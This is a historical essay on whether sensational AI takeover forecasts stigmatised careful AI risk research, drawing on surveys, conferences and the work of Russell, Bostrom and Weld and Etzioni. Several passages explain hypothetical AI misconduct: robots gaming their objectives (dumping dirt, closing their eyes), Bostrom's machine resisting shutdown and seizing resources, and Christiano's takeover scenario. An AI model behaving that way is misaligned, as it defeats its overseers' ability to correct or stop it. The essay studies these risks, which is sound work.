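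The researcher rebutted a claim that the institute had not made, which is unusually direct evidence that an earlier forecast got in the way of a later argument. It is still one anecdote, told second-hand by an interested party. One commenter knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name. Another asked whether anyone had rigorous evidence before the institute did something expensive and risky, and a third thought that some of its people did more damage than its name. The institute had also helped create the association it now regretted, by choosing the word "Singularity" and running an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. The forecaster who embarrassed it was an optimist, and nobody in the story confused the institute with Warwick or de Garis.

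The public explanation was different. On 30 January, MIRI (2013) announced that the organisation would become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Singularity University, a company Kurzweil had co-founded, had bought the Summit in December, and the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. The announcement did not criticise Kurzweil, but it did mention market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute therefore chose a deliberately uninformative name, on the model of the Santa Fe Institute.

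The sale probably decided the timing of the name change, since the LessWrong post had described a change within a year as very unlikely. Besides changing its name, the institute gave up the Summit, passed its courses on rational thinking to another organisation and put research at the centre of its work. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described this as a move from "movement-building" to technical research.

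### What Russell and Bostrom argued

Stuart Russell had raised the subject inside the field before Warwick's book came out. In 1995 he and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the standard textbook, and near the end they asked, "What if we do succeed?" They pointed out that researchers trying to build intelligent machines had given little thought to what would follow, but they did not predict a takeover.

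Russell's later answer focused on the objectives people give machines. Dafoe and Russell wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger comes from deploying something that is better at achieving objectives than the people who specified them, when those people cannot predict or perhaps reverse what it does. A machine could be dangerous in this way, they wrote, without becoming conscious and malevolent. They credited Wiener's 1960 paper with identifying the problem. The textbook's example was a robot vacuum cleaner whose objective is to clean up as much dirt as possible. Its best plan is to dump its dirt on the floor and clean it up again, for ever. Making the robot more intelligent would not help, because it is already doing exactly what its designers asked for.

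In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed that engineers stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain about what these are, and learn about them from how people behave. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot has a plan whose value to its owner could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely:

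- If the robot carries out the plan at once, the average result is +10.
- If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
- If it lets the owner decide, she stops it in the 40 percent of cases where the plan would harm her. In the other 60 percent the plan goes ahead, with an average value of +30. The average over all the cases is 0.6 × 30, or +18.

The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch in the owner's hands. This result depends on the owner recognising a bad plan in time, and Wiener doubted that people could do that with a fast machine. The robot also loses its incentive to leave the switch alone if it becomes certain, rightly or wrongly, that it knows what the owner wants. But researchers can work on these objections, which they could not do with Warwick's claim that machines would dominate.

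Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, filled a different gap in Warwick's argument. Warwick had needed people, or evolution, to give a machine the goal of preserving itself. Bostrom argued that a capable machine would have a reason to preserve itself whatever its goal, because it could not achieve the goal if somebody switched it off. For the same reason, it would seek money, energy and raw materials. He also argued that intelligence does not bring good values with it, so a superintelligence might pursue a goal as trivial as making paperclips and use up the planet in the process. His argument explains why a machine might resist people without hating them. It applies only to a machine that pursues its goal consistently over long periods, and Bostrom had to assume that engineers would build one.

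| | When | What goes wrong | Confidence | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Robots better than people at every job by about 2040 | Abandoned robot companies evolve in space and want the Earth | At least 50 percent | Laws to control robot companies |
| Warwick | "The not too distant future" | Machines rule people, as people rule animals | Certain | An anti-proliferation treaty |
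| De Garis | Late twenty-first century | People fight a war over whether to build artilects | Anything from "may" to "will" | A public debate, while he went on building |
| Russell | More than 25 years away | A machine pursues a badly stated objective too well | A possibility that justifies work now | Research on machines that are uncertain what people want |
| Bostrom | No precise date | A superintelligence pursues its goal at humanity's expense | Likely, unless somebody first learns how to control it | Research on control before anyone builds one |

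Russell and Bostrom were at least as alarming as the forecasters about how badly things could go, but they gave a mechanism that others could examine and a research problem that followed from it. They also relied less on dates. Bostrom had named a date in his 1998 paper, but he later wrote that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a breakthrough was near. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research rejected Kurzweil's premise that AI capabilities progressed "exponentially" in general. They expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted to start early because the research might itself take several decades.

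Later advocates sometimes made careful arguments in alarming language. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes Bostrom comparing humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". Some advocates have been as certain as Warwick. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99 percent chance of catastrophe and contrasts it with an estimate of effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks.

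Newspapers could also sensationalize the topic themselves. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalled saying at the World Economic Forum in January 2015 that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. The Daily Telegraph soon warned in a headline that "sociopathic" robots could overrun the human race within a generation, and illustrated the article with Terminator robots.

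### A private meeting in Puerto Rico

Earlier that month, the organisers of a conference in San Juan had taken precautions against this sort of coverage. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says that, to keep the discussion candid, they invited no journalists and let nobody share another participant's remarks without permission. They did not announce the conference until it was over, according to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*. The institute was a new organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and Tallinn and CSER helped pay for the event.

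The scientific committee consisted largely of people whom AI researchers already respected. It included Russell, Norvig, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and both co-chairs of the 2009 AAAI panel, Horvitz and Selman. Shanahan, who had protested about the Turing test event a few months before, was also a member. The programme opened with talks on law, economics and how to create human-level AI, and a talk by Russell on the long-term future. The organisers left the most contentious subject until the second evening, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke, and the panel that followed included Vinge, so the organisers were evidently willing to be seen with at least one of the earlier forecasters.

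With advice from the participants, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out an agenda that began with the possible benefits, including an end to disease and poverty. It appeared in AI Magazine, which had published de Garis's first warning in 1989. Russell and colleagues asked for research on jobs, on liability for accidents and on four technical problems:

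- Verification: proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity: making sure that a system that meets those requirements does not still do something unwanted, as the vacuum cleaner does.
- Security: preventing people from deliberately manipulating a system.
- Control: keeping people able to correct a system after it has started to operate.

Russell and colleagues presented their 2015 research agenda as a continuation of the 2009 panel's work. They discussed machines that surpass people only in the second half, where they argued that if the probability of building such machines was not negligible, some research now was worthwhile, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. As evidence that the probability was not negligible, they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought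 of the chain reaction. Their examples were one-sided, since they could as easily have cited Simon, who had expected too much too soon. But their argument needs only a modest probability, and Simon's failure does not make it negligible. The insurance comparison is weaker, because a homeowner knows that the policy will pay out, whereas nobody knew whether research done in 2015 would apply to machines built decades later.

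Nearly 7,000 people signed an open letter based on the document. Someone who cared only about self-driving cars could have signed it, so the number is poor evidence of how many feared losing control. But the letter's breadth was probably useful, because it let researchers publicly support the subject without endorsing a forecast. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), the executive director of CSER, was similarly measured in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He promised great benefits and assured readers that most experts thought human-level AI was "decades away at least", then added that people needed that time to prepare.

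*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) went further in making the subject look ordinary. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, wrote it for people who build learning systems. Two of the six, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico. The six defined an accident as harmful behaviour resulting from poor design, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways this can happen. The robot might knock over a vase to work faster. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. It cannot ask a person about every decision, so it must learn from limited feedback. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

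Amodei and his colleagues wrote that researchers could discuss accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong objective. Bostrom had made that scenario famous. They added that such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. By 2016, therefore, some safety researchers were distancing themselves from the careful advocates too, even though they were working on much the same problem as Russell.

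### Dreyfus refuses a questionnaire

Even a questionnaire about the future of AI could annoy people. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The two researchers avoided the terms "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and even "artificial intelligence" so that nobody would connect the questions with a particular camp.

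Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had been criticising AI since the 1960s, refused to answer the questionnaire. He called it biased and a waste of time, and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". The survey had not said that superintelligence was imminent, and it let people answer "never". The reason Dreyfus gave was the field's own record. He had watched Simon's and Minsky's deadlines pass, so his scepticism did not depend on Warwick.

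Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had stayed silent too, since only 170 people replied. They wrote personally to 28 of those who had not and got three more answers. These did not suggest that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, though three answers are too few to settle the question. Half of all respondents saw at least an even chance of such machines by 2040. On average, respondents gave a 31 percent probability to an outcome that would be bad or extremely bad for humanity, but two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general-purpose AI. The 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers gave an average of 21 percent.

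Müller and Bostrom also cited a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it "substantial", though Michie gave no exact numbers. The poll shows that many computer scientists were willing to answer such a question before Lighthill's report or any of the famous forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s, and that some of them already saw a substantial risk.

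### Overpopulation on Mars and the Luddite Award

Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu by 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. He repeated the comparison in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, adding that people had not yet landed on Mars.

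Ng argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Programs that translated English into Chinese had been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He was right that new ideas were needed, but they came within a few years, and AI systems now translate fluently and do much of the work of a skilled programmer. His suggestion that a dangerous machine might be hundreds or thousands of years away is now much harder to defend than Bostrom's refusal to give a date.

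Ng's comparison was also weak because a colony on Mars would fill up slowly, and its inhabitants would see the problem coming. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng was also answering a claim that Russell and Bostrom had not made, since neither expected software to turn evil or thought it had to be conscious to be dangerous.

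Ng did not mention the forecasters of the 1990s either. The Splinter article presented him as weary of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Ng complained in a follow-up email to the journalist Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that hype about "evil killer robots" distracted from the threat to jobs, such as those of 3.5 million American truck drivers. Fortune (2016) reported him saying that he did not object to a committee on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it".

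Others also focused on the celebrities. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers and quoted some who were, including Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. He objected that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". This is a good reply to Warwick, who had argued that intelligence leads directly to domination. It is less effective against Russell, because companies have a commercial reason to make intelligent systems autonomous and now sell many that are.

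In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gave "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" its annual Luddite Award for the previous year's worst anti-technology ideas. ITIF (2016) reported that they had won 27 percent of a public vote on ten candidates, including opponents of red-light cameras, but did not give the number of voters. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites, but said that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would frighten politicians and the public and so reduce support for research. He singled out Musk's remark that AI researchers were "summoning the demon".

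AI researchers had feared a similar chain reaction since 1984, though at that time they expected it to start with broken promises. No such chain reaction followed the warnings of 2015, and investment in AI grew enormously over the next decade. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a post on a blog of the main American society for computer scientists, called the whole exercise of giving a Luddite Award "dumb".

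### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Etzioni then tried to measure what experts thought. In March 2016 AAAI sent 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions to AI, a single question on his behalf. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied:

| Answer | Share |
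|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5 percent of the fellows as sceptics. He wrote in MIT Technology Review that few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. He also printed comments from the fellows, one of whom called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and was tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

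Russell was one of the 80 respondents. He had answered "more than 25 years", and was surprised that this was taken to mean he saw no threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied that Etzioni had not asked about a threat, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the highly cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. The correction is fair, although that group included only 29 people. Dafoe and Russell added that a danger more than 25 years away can still deserve attention, as climate change does.

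Dafoe and Russell were less reliable on history. They listed Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky as people who had warned of the danger but who, to their knowledge, had never said that superintelligent AI was imminent. But Good had thought such a machine likely before the end of the twentieth century, and Life magazine had attributed a much shorter timetable to Minsky, though he disputed it. The list also left out Moravec, Vinge, Warwick, de Garis and Joy. Anyone defending the subject's reputation might likewise have chosen its distinguished figures over its more embarrassing ones.

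On 2 November, Etzioni apologised publicly for printing the comparison with Trump, having already apologised to Bostrom privately. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but did not withdraw his own conclusion. A larger survey of AI researchers that year included a direct question about the danger. AI Impacts reported that the median respondent gave AI a one in twenty chance of being extremely bad on balance. Nearly half wanted the field to do more safety research, while 11 percent thought it already gave safety too much priority.

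## Whether the predictions caused the stigma

In 1967, Minsky and other pioneers were already avoiding the word "robot" because it sounded like science fiction, so some stigma existed before the forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s. Those forecasts could still have made it worse, or turned a general suspicion of AI researchers' claims into contempt for anyone who worried about losing control of machines. We can't observe how computer scientists would have received Russell and Bostrom if Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil, Warwick, de Garis and Joy had never published. But a sensational prediction could harm a careful one in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

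| Kind of harm | How it would work | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt by association | People judge careful advocates by the forecasters they resemble | Critics who answer Russell or Bostrom with objections that apply only to Kurzweil or Warwick |
| Distrust after false alarms | People stop listening once predicted disasters fail to happen | Critics who cite forecasts of takeover whose dates have passed |
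| A penalty for seeking publicity | Scientists think less of colleagues who court journalists | Complaints about a person's manner, and careful researchers who lose standing when they speak in public |
| Displacement | Loud predictions take the attention and money that careful work needs | Careful papers that editors, funders or colleagues rejected or ignored |

### Guilt by association

Critics sometimes answered the wrong person. The clearest case is the AI researcher who answered the Singularity Institute with a critique of Kurzweil. Something similar happened to Russell. In May 2014 he, Hawking and the physicists Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark warned in The Independent that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last". The roboticist Ken Goldberg quoted this in a review of three books for Nature, and Siegel shared the review on the website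 Robohub under the title *Countering singularity sensationalism*. That title put a conditional warning, co-written by a leading AI researcher, in the same category as forecasts of the singularity. The four partly invited this by tying their article to *Transcendence*, a new Hollywood film about a scientist who uploads his mind.

Kurzweil's name still came up in 2025, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's survey of AI experts. Field gave each expert a short passage to read, and one complained that it resembled the thinking in Kurzweil's books. The respondent took those books to claim that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person. Kurzweil had said that hardware was not enough, so the respondent was rejecting a cruder argument than the one Kurzweil made.

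These cases all involve the singularity, and two of them name Kurzweil, the most optimistic of the forecasters. They suggest that he gave careful advocates a reputation for extrapolating trends too far, rather than for alarmism. Comparable cases involving Warwick or de Garis are hard to find. Technology journalists brought up Warwick's past in 2014 to discredit Warwick himself.

Britain became one of the main centres of research on AI risk within fifteen years of Warwick's *March of the Machines*, which suggests that the book did not make the subject too disreputable to study there. Any serious damage from Warwick should have been worst in Britain, where he was best known. But Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, DeepMind's founders set up their company in London in 2010, and Cambridge announced its centre in 2012. The university projects are weak evidence about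 attitudes in computer science departments, because philosophers and an astronomer led them.

### False alarms

Research on tornadoes gives some idea of the harm false alarms can do. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, with deaths and injuries from tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between places, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, other things being equal. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

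Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had stopped heeding warnings, but they did not observe anyone ignoring one. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter or protected themselves in other ways. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. People may misreport what they do in an emergency, so the survey does not overturn the evidence from casualties, but it makes the size of the effect of false alarms uncertain even for tornadoes.

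Any such effect should be weaker for forecasts of machine takeover than for tornado warnings. Tornado warnings come from an official service that residents hear from repeatedly, and residents know within hours whether a warning was right. Takeover forecasts came from a handful of unconnected people, and most gave dates decades away. Few of those dates had passed by 2010. The main exception was the 2007 date in the publicity for Warwick's book, and none of the critics who replied to Russell and Bostrom cited it.

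AI researchers, however, had repeatedly promised success and failed to deliver. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes Simmons and Sutter's finding that "local, recent" false alarms increased casualties. For a computer scientist in the 1990s, the collapse of the market for expert systems was local and recent, unlike the war de Garis predicted for the late twenty-first century. If the tornado research applies to AI at all, it supports the older explanation that computer scientists distrusted grand claims because of their own field's broken promises.

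### The penalty for publicity

Scientists resented Warwick's publicity, as the dispute over the Christmas Lectures showed. Experiments on protest movements suggest how such resentment might spread from a person to a cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which extreme tactics reduced support for a cause because people identified less with the movement behind it. The researchers counted inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property, and noted that such tactics are good at attracting publicity. Warwick's talk of slavery was inflammatory, but he did not block roads, and members of the public reading about protesters may react differently from professors reading about a colleague.

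The people later criticised for publicity were mostly those seeking it at the time. Ng complained about Musk and Hawking, and Musk was singled out for the Luddite Award. Price and Rees gave interviews about their new centre without any obvious loss of standing. Later advocates did fear that publicity would hurt them, and the organisers in Puerto Rico kept journalists away in January 2015. But the coverage they had reason to fear was of Musk, who attended, rather than of a book from 1997.

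Resentment of publicity may have done more harm by keeping careful people quiet. Warwick's behaviour was part of the reason Colton's society avoided long-term predictions, though that was the society's own choice.

### A call to arms in 1994

If sensational predictions had crowded out careful work, researchers who wrote about dangerous machines in the 1990s should have struggled to publish or find an audience. *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), by the University of Washington computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, is a good test. They took the title from Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They called the paper "a call to arms" and argued that society would reject autonomous machines unless researchers had a credible way of making them safe.

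Their examples were deliberately modest. A construction robot told to fill a pothole repairs the road but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files. Both machines follow their orders, and the harm comes from what the orders leave out. Wiener had illustrated the same problem with his bottle factory.

Weld and Etzioni turned part of Asimov's law into two instructions that a planning program could obey. The first, "dont-disturb", forbids the agent to make a given condition false at any point in its plan. Suppose the condition is that every file either still exists or has a backup on tape, and the agent is considering whether to delete a research paper. Before adding that step to its plan, it checks the step against the condition and finds that the deletion would break it if the paper has no backup. It then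 has four options:

- Disavow the harm, if the result was already true before the agent started. Here it was not, because the paper still exists.
- Confront the threat, if the step does damage only in certain circumstances, by making sure that those circumstances do not arise. Deletion always removes the file, so this fails too.
- Evade the threat by making something else true that keeps the condition satisfied. The agent can copy the paper to tape and then delete it.
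- Refuse to take the step and look for another plan.

The second instruction, "restore", means that the agent should clean up after itself. An agent that unpacks a compressed file to search it should compress it again afterwards. A direct order overrides "restore" but not "dont-disturb", so the agent may leave a mess if told to but may not destroy files. Each check is quick because the work grows only with a step's number of effects times the length of the condition.

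The method relied on the strong assumptions that the agent knew everything relevant about its starting situation, nothing else changed while it worked, and every action had a predictable result. A program tidying a disk might come close to meeting these conditions, but a robot on a highway would not. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these limits and ended with a list of open questions, including whether their instructions were the right way to represent harm.

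Other researchers took them seriously. The main American AI conference accepted the paper, and the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research had helped pay for the work. Roger Clarke's *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993) had already begun a two-part discussion of the laws' implications for information technology. It appeared in *Computer*, a magazine of the electrical engineers' society that later mocked the singularity. None of these people lost respectability by using Asimov, so an association with science fiction did not discredit work that also offered a method.

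The replies came after Warwick's book. In 2000, Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory responded in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* to the call for machines that change their own plans as they learn. She represented a plan as a finite list of states with rules for moving between them, so that a program could search every state the agent might reach for violations of a rule such as never deleting a user's file. She proved that some kinds of learning could never break certain rules, so the agent didn't need to check again. For other kinds she found faster checks, one of them up to half a billion times faster than starting over. To show why this mattered, she described a 1991 accident rather than a robot uprising. AT&T lost power because it had connected its own generators to New York's overloaded power grid, and the failures that followed shut down air travel across the country.

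A year later David Pynadath and Milind Tambe presented a paper subtitled "A Response to the Call to Arms". The published version, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2002), dealt with teams of software agents that decide when to hand a decision to a person. Pynadath and Tambe added rules that forbid or require certain behaviour, proved that their algorithm followed them, and tested it in real use. Tambe later chaired one of the three groups on the AAAI panel.

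This is strong evidence against displacement within computer science. Researchers could publish on preventing machines from doing harm, and win public funding for it, both before and after Warwick predicted that robots would rule. But there was little of this work, and none of it dealt with machines more intelligent than their makers. A paper on that subject might have been received less well. Displacement is also much more plausible in newspapers, where research on deleting files safely would never have drawn as much attention as a prediction that machines would enslave people.

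### Older causes

Even without the predictions, the same stigma could have come from failed promises, science fiction, competition for funding, the lack of a workable research problem or sincere disagreement. One way to compare these explanations is to look at what changed after about 2012, when computer scientists began to take the danger more seriously.

| Possible cause | Present by the 1970s? | Cited by critics? | Eased after 2012? |
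|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational forecasts of takeover | Only occasionally, as in Life | Kurzweil fairly often, Warwick and de Garis hardly at all | No, warnings became more frequent |
| Failed promises of AI | Yes | Yes, by Dreyfus and others | Yes, as machines learned to see, hear and translate |
| Science fiction | Yes | Constantly | No |
| Competition for funding | Yes | Indirectly, as a fear that alarm would cut research | Partly, as donors began to pay for safety work |
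| No workable research problem | Yes | Yes, by Ng | Yes |
| Sincere disagreement | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The causes that later eased are the most likely to have held the subject back. Nobody withdrew *March of the Machines* or *The Singularity Is Near*, and newspapers went on illustrating articles about AI with Terminator robots. Yet by 2015, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed respected professors and industry scientists who had spoken strongly about extreme risk or a near-term singularity. By then, AI had started to work and researchers had more problems to study. But advocates whom computer scientists already respected, such as Russell, arrived at about the same time, so this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the other changes.

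The lack of a workable problem probably mattered more than it seems. According to *The Era of Global Risk*, most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 was extremely speculative. Turing had admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He thought conjectures were useful, and harmless so long as writers made clear "which are proved facts and which are conjectures", which Warwick's forecast plainly did not do. But even a careful writer in 1997 would have had little to offer a graduate student who wanted to prevent a machine takeover. Gordon could check a plan against a rule because she could list every state the plan allowed. Nobody could do this for a machine that did not exist, and even for ordinary agents the work grew exponentially with the number of agents.

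Competition for funding is the hardest cause to assess, because few researchers would admit to it. ITIF, however, worried openly that talk of doomsday would reduce support for the field. The same incentive could also push researchers to exaggerate, since a machine that might take over the world sounds more worth funding than one that cannot find an everyday object.

Etzioni is the best evidence that many doubters simply disagreed. He co-wrote the call to arms in 1994, long before his survey provoked Russell in 2016, so he could hardly have thought it disreputable to worry about machines that harm people. His doubts about superintelligence can be explained without any embarrassment over Warwick.

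The sensational predictions were therefore probably a minor cause of the stigma in computer science. Without them, researchers could still have dismissed Russell and Bostrom by citing Simon's deadlines, HAL or the lack of anything to work on. Kurzweil did the most identifiable harm, because he fixed one meaning of "singularity" that others then had to disown. Warwick gave British AI researchers a vivid example of what they did not want to be, but they already disapproved of such talk. This conclusion could change, because nobody surveyed computer scientists before 2010 about why they avoided the subject. A set of rejected grant applications whose reviewers named Warwick or de Garis would be strong evidence against it, but none of the later advocates mentions one in their recollections.

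### How the predictions may have helped

The forecasters also attracted interest, which for some purposes may have outweighed the embarrassment. In his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci drew on interviews with roboticists and AI researchers to argue that the visions of Moravec and Kurzweil resemble the apocalyptic traditions of Judaism and Christianity. In both, believers expect to leave a flawed world for a perfect one and live forever in a new body, which for Moravec would be a machine. Geraci argued that Moravec's and Kurzweil's popular books brought robotics and AI prestige and money, and influenced funders such as the National Science Foundation to prioritize such research. His related article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), described the belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds as ubiquitous in public discussion.

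If Geraci is right, the predictions raised the standing of AI while making worry about it less respectable. Both could happen because a book that embarrassed a professor might still impress a funding official. But the National Science Foundation had many reasons to pay for robotics, including industry and defence, so it is hard to know how much of its money the books attracted. Any such money would have gone mainly towards making machines more capable, with no particular benefit to people who wanted to make them safe.

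The effect of the forecasts is clearer for individuals. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has said that he formed his expectations about human-level AI around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, has written that he decided what to do with his life at sixteen, when he read a passage by Vinge about superhuman intelligence. Both later influenced the study of AI risk, and Legg's company helped bring powerful AI closer. Their accounts show that the forecasts recruited some able people, but not whether they attracted more people than they put off, because a student who read the same books, thought them ridiculous and chose another subject would have had no reason to write about it.

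Sociologists have a further reason to think that extremists can help moderates. The more extreme part of a movement, which they call its radical flank, might make moderates look worse by association or more reasonable by contrast. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one group of activists, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately. They then all read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated it.

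In the experiment on climate activists, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars, while the peaceful version held marches and teach-ins. Support for the second, moderate group averaged 73.2 when the first group was radical and 69.3 when it was peaceful. An experiment on animal rights gave a similar result. In both experiments the difference was about a seventh of a standard deviation, so most people's opinions would have shifted very little. When the first group was radical, participants thought the second group less extreme and identified with it more.

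The result does not transfer well to Warwick and Russell. Radical tactics produced the effect, whereas radical aims made no reliable difference to support for the moderate group, and a forecast of robot rule is more like a radical aim than a radical tactic. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Simpson and colleagues warned that with more time in between, people might instead judge the moderates by their impression of the radicals. Seventeen years separated *March of the Machines* from *Superintelligence*. The contrast may still have helped the moderates when a single newspaper article quoted both kinds of advocate, and Price's "flaky concern" may have sounded more sensible to somebody who remembered Warwick.

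### The subject's standing in 2025 and 2026

Severin Field's survey came close to testing directly whether a sensational text puts experts off. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. He randomly assigned each participant one of four readings: an extract from Joy's essay, an extract from Russell, a dramatic account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary Wired article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated nine statements about AI before and after reading.

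Participants found Russell's extract the most convincing, but none of the readings reliably changed their opinions, and Joy's essay did not turn them against the subject. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Reading one extract for a few minutes also cannot reproduce the effect of years of headlines. Still, if alarming prose strongly repelled experts, even a small experiment might have shown some sign of it.

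The survey also shows how respectable the topic had become by 2025. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet about 43 percent thought people generally overstated catastrophic risks, and 42 percent thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about. These answers suggest that experts could now reject the conclusion without thinking the question disreputable. The figures may overstate the topic's respectability, because the response rate was about 10 percent and safety researchers made up 9 percent of the sample.

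Many respondents were still unfamiliar with the subject after the stigma had faded. Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, although it is the usual name for Bostrom's argument about self-preservation. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think the risks were overstated. Field suggested that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about the risks have more reason to read about them.

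Some critics still attacked the subject through its origins. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in the journal First Monday that the race to build human-level AI grew out of a bundle of ideologies, including transhumanism and belief in the singularity, which they traced to eugenics. An idea's origins don't determine whether a machine could escape control, though they may help explain who pays for research and what they hope to get. Gebru and Torres also wanted engineers to build systems with a defined purpose that someone can test, similar to what Weld and Etzioni had asked for. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, a review of a book by Adam Becker, likewise remarked that a future of space colonies run by superintelligent AI may seem like science fiction. Both critiques targeted wealthy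 and powerful people, so contempt for eccentric professors no longer explains the hostility.

In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, hosted Paul Christiano for three evenings of public lectures in Toronto. Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that avoided extreme scenarios. But according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he opened the lectures by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he called his most important sentence. He defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

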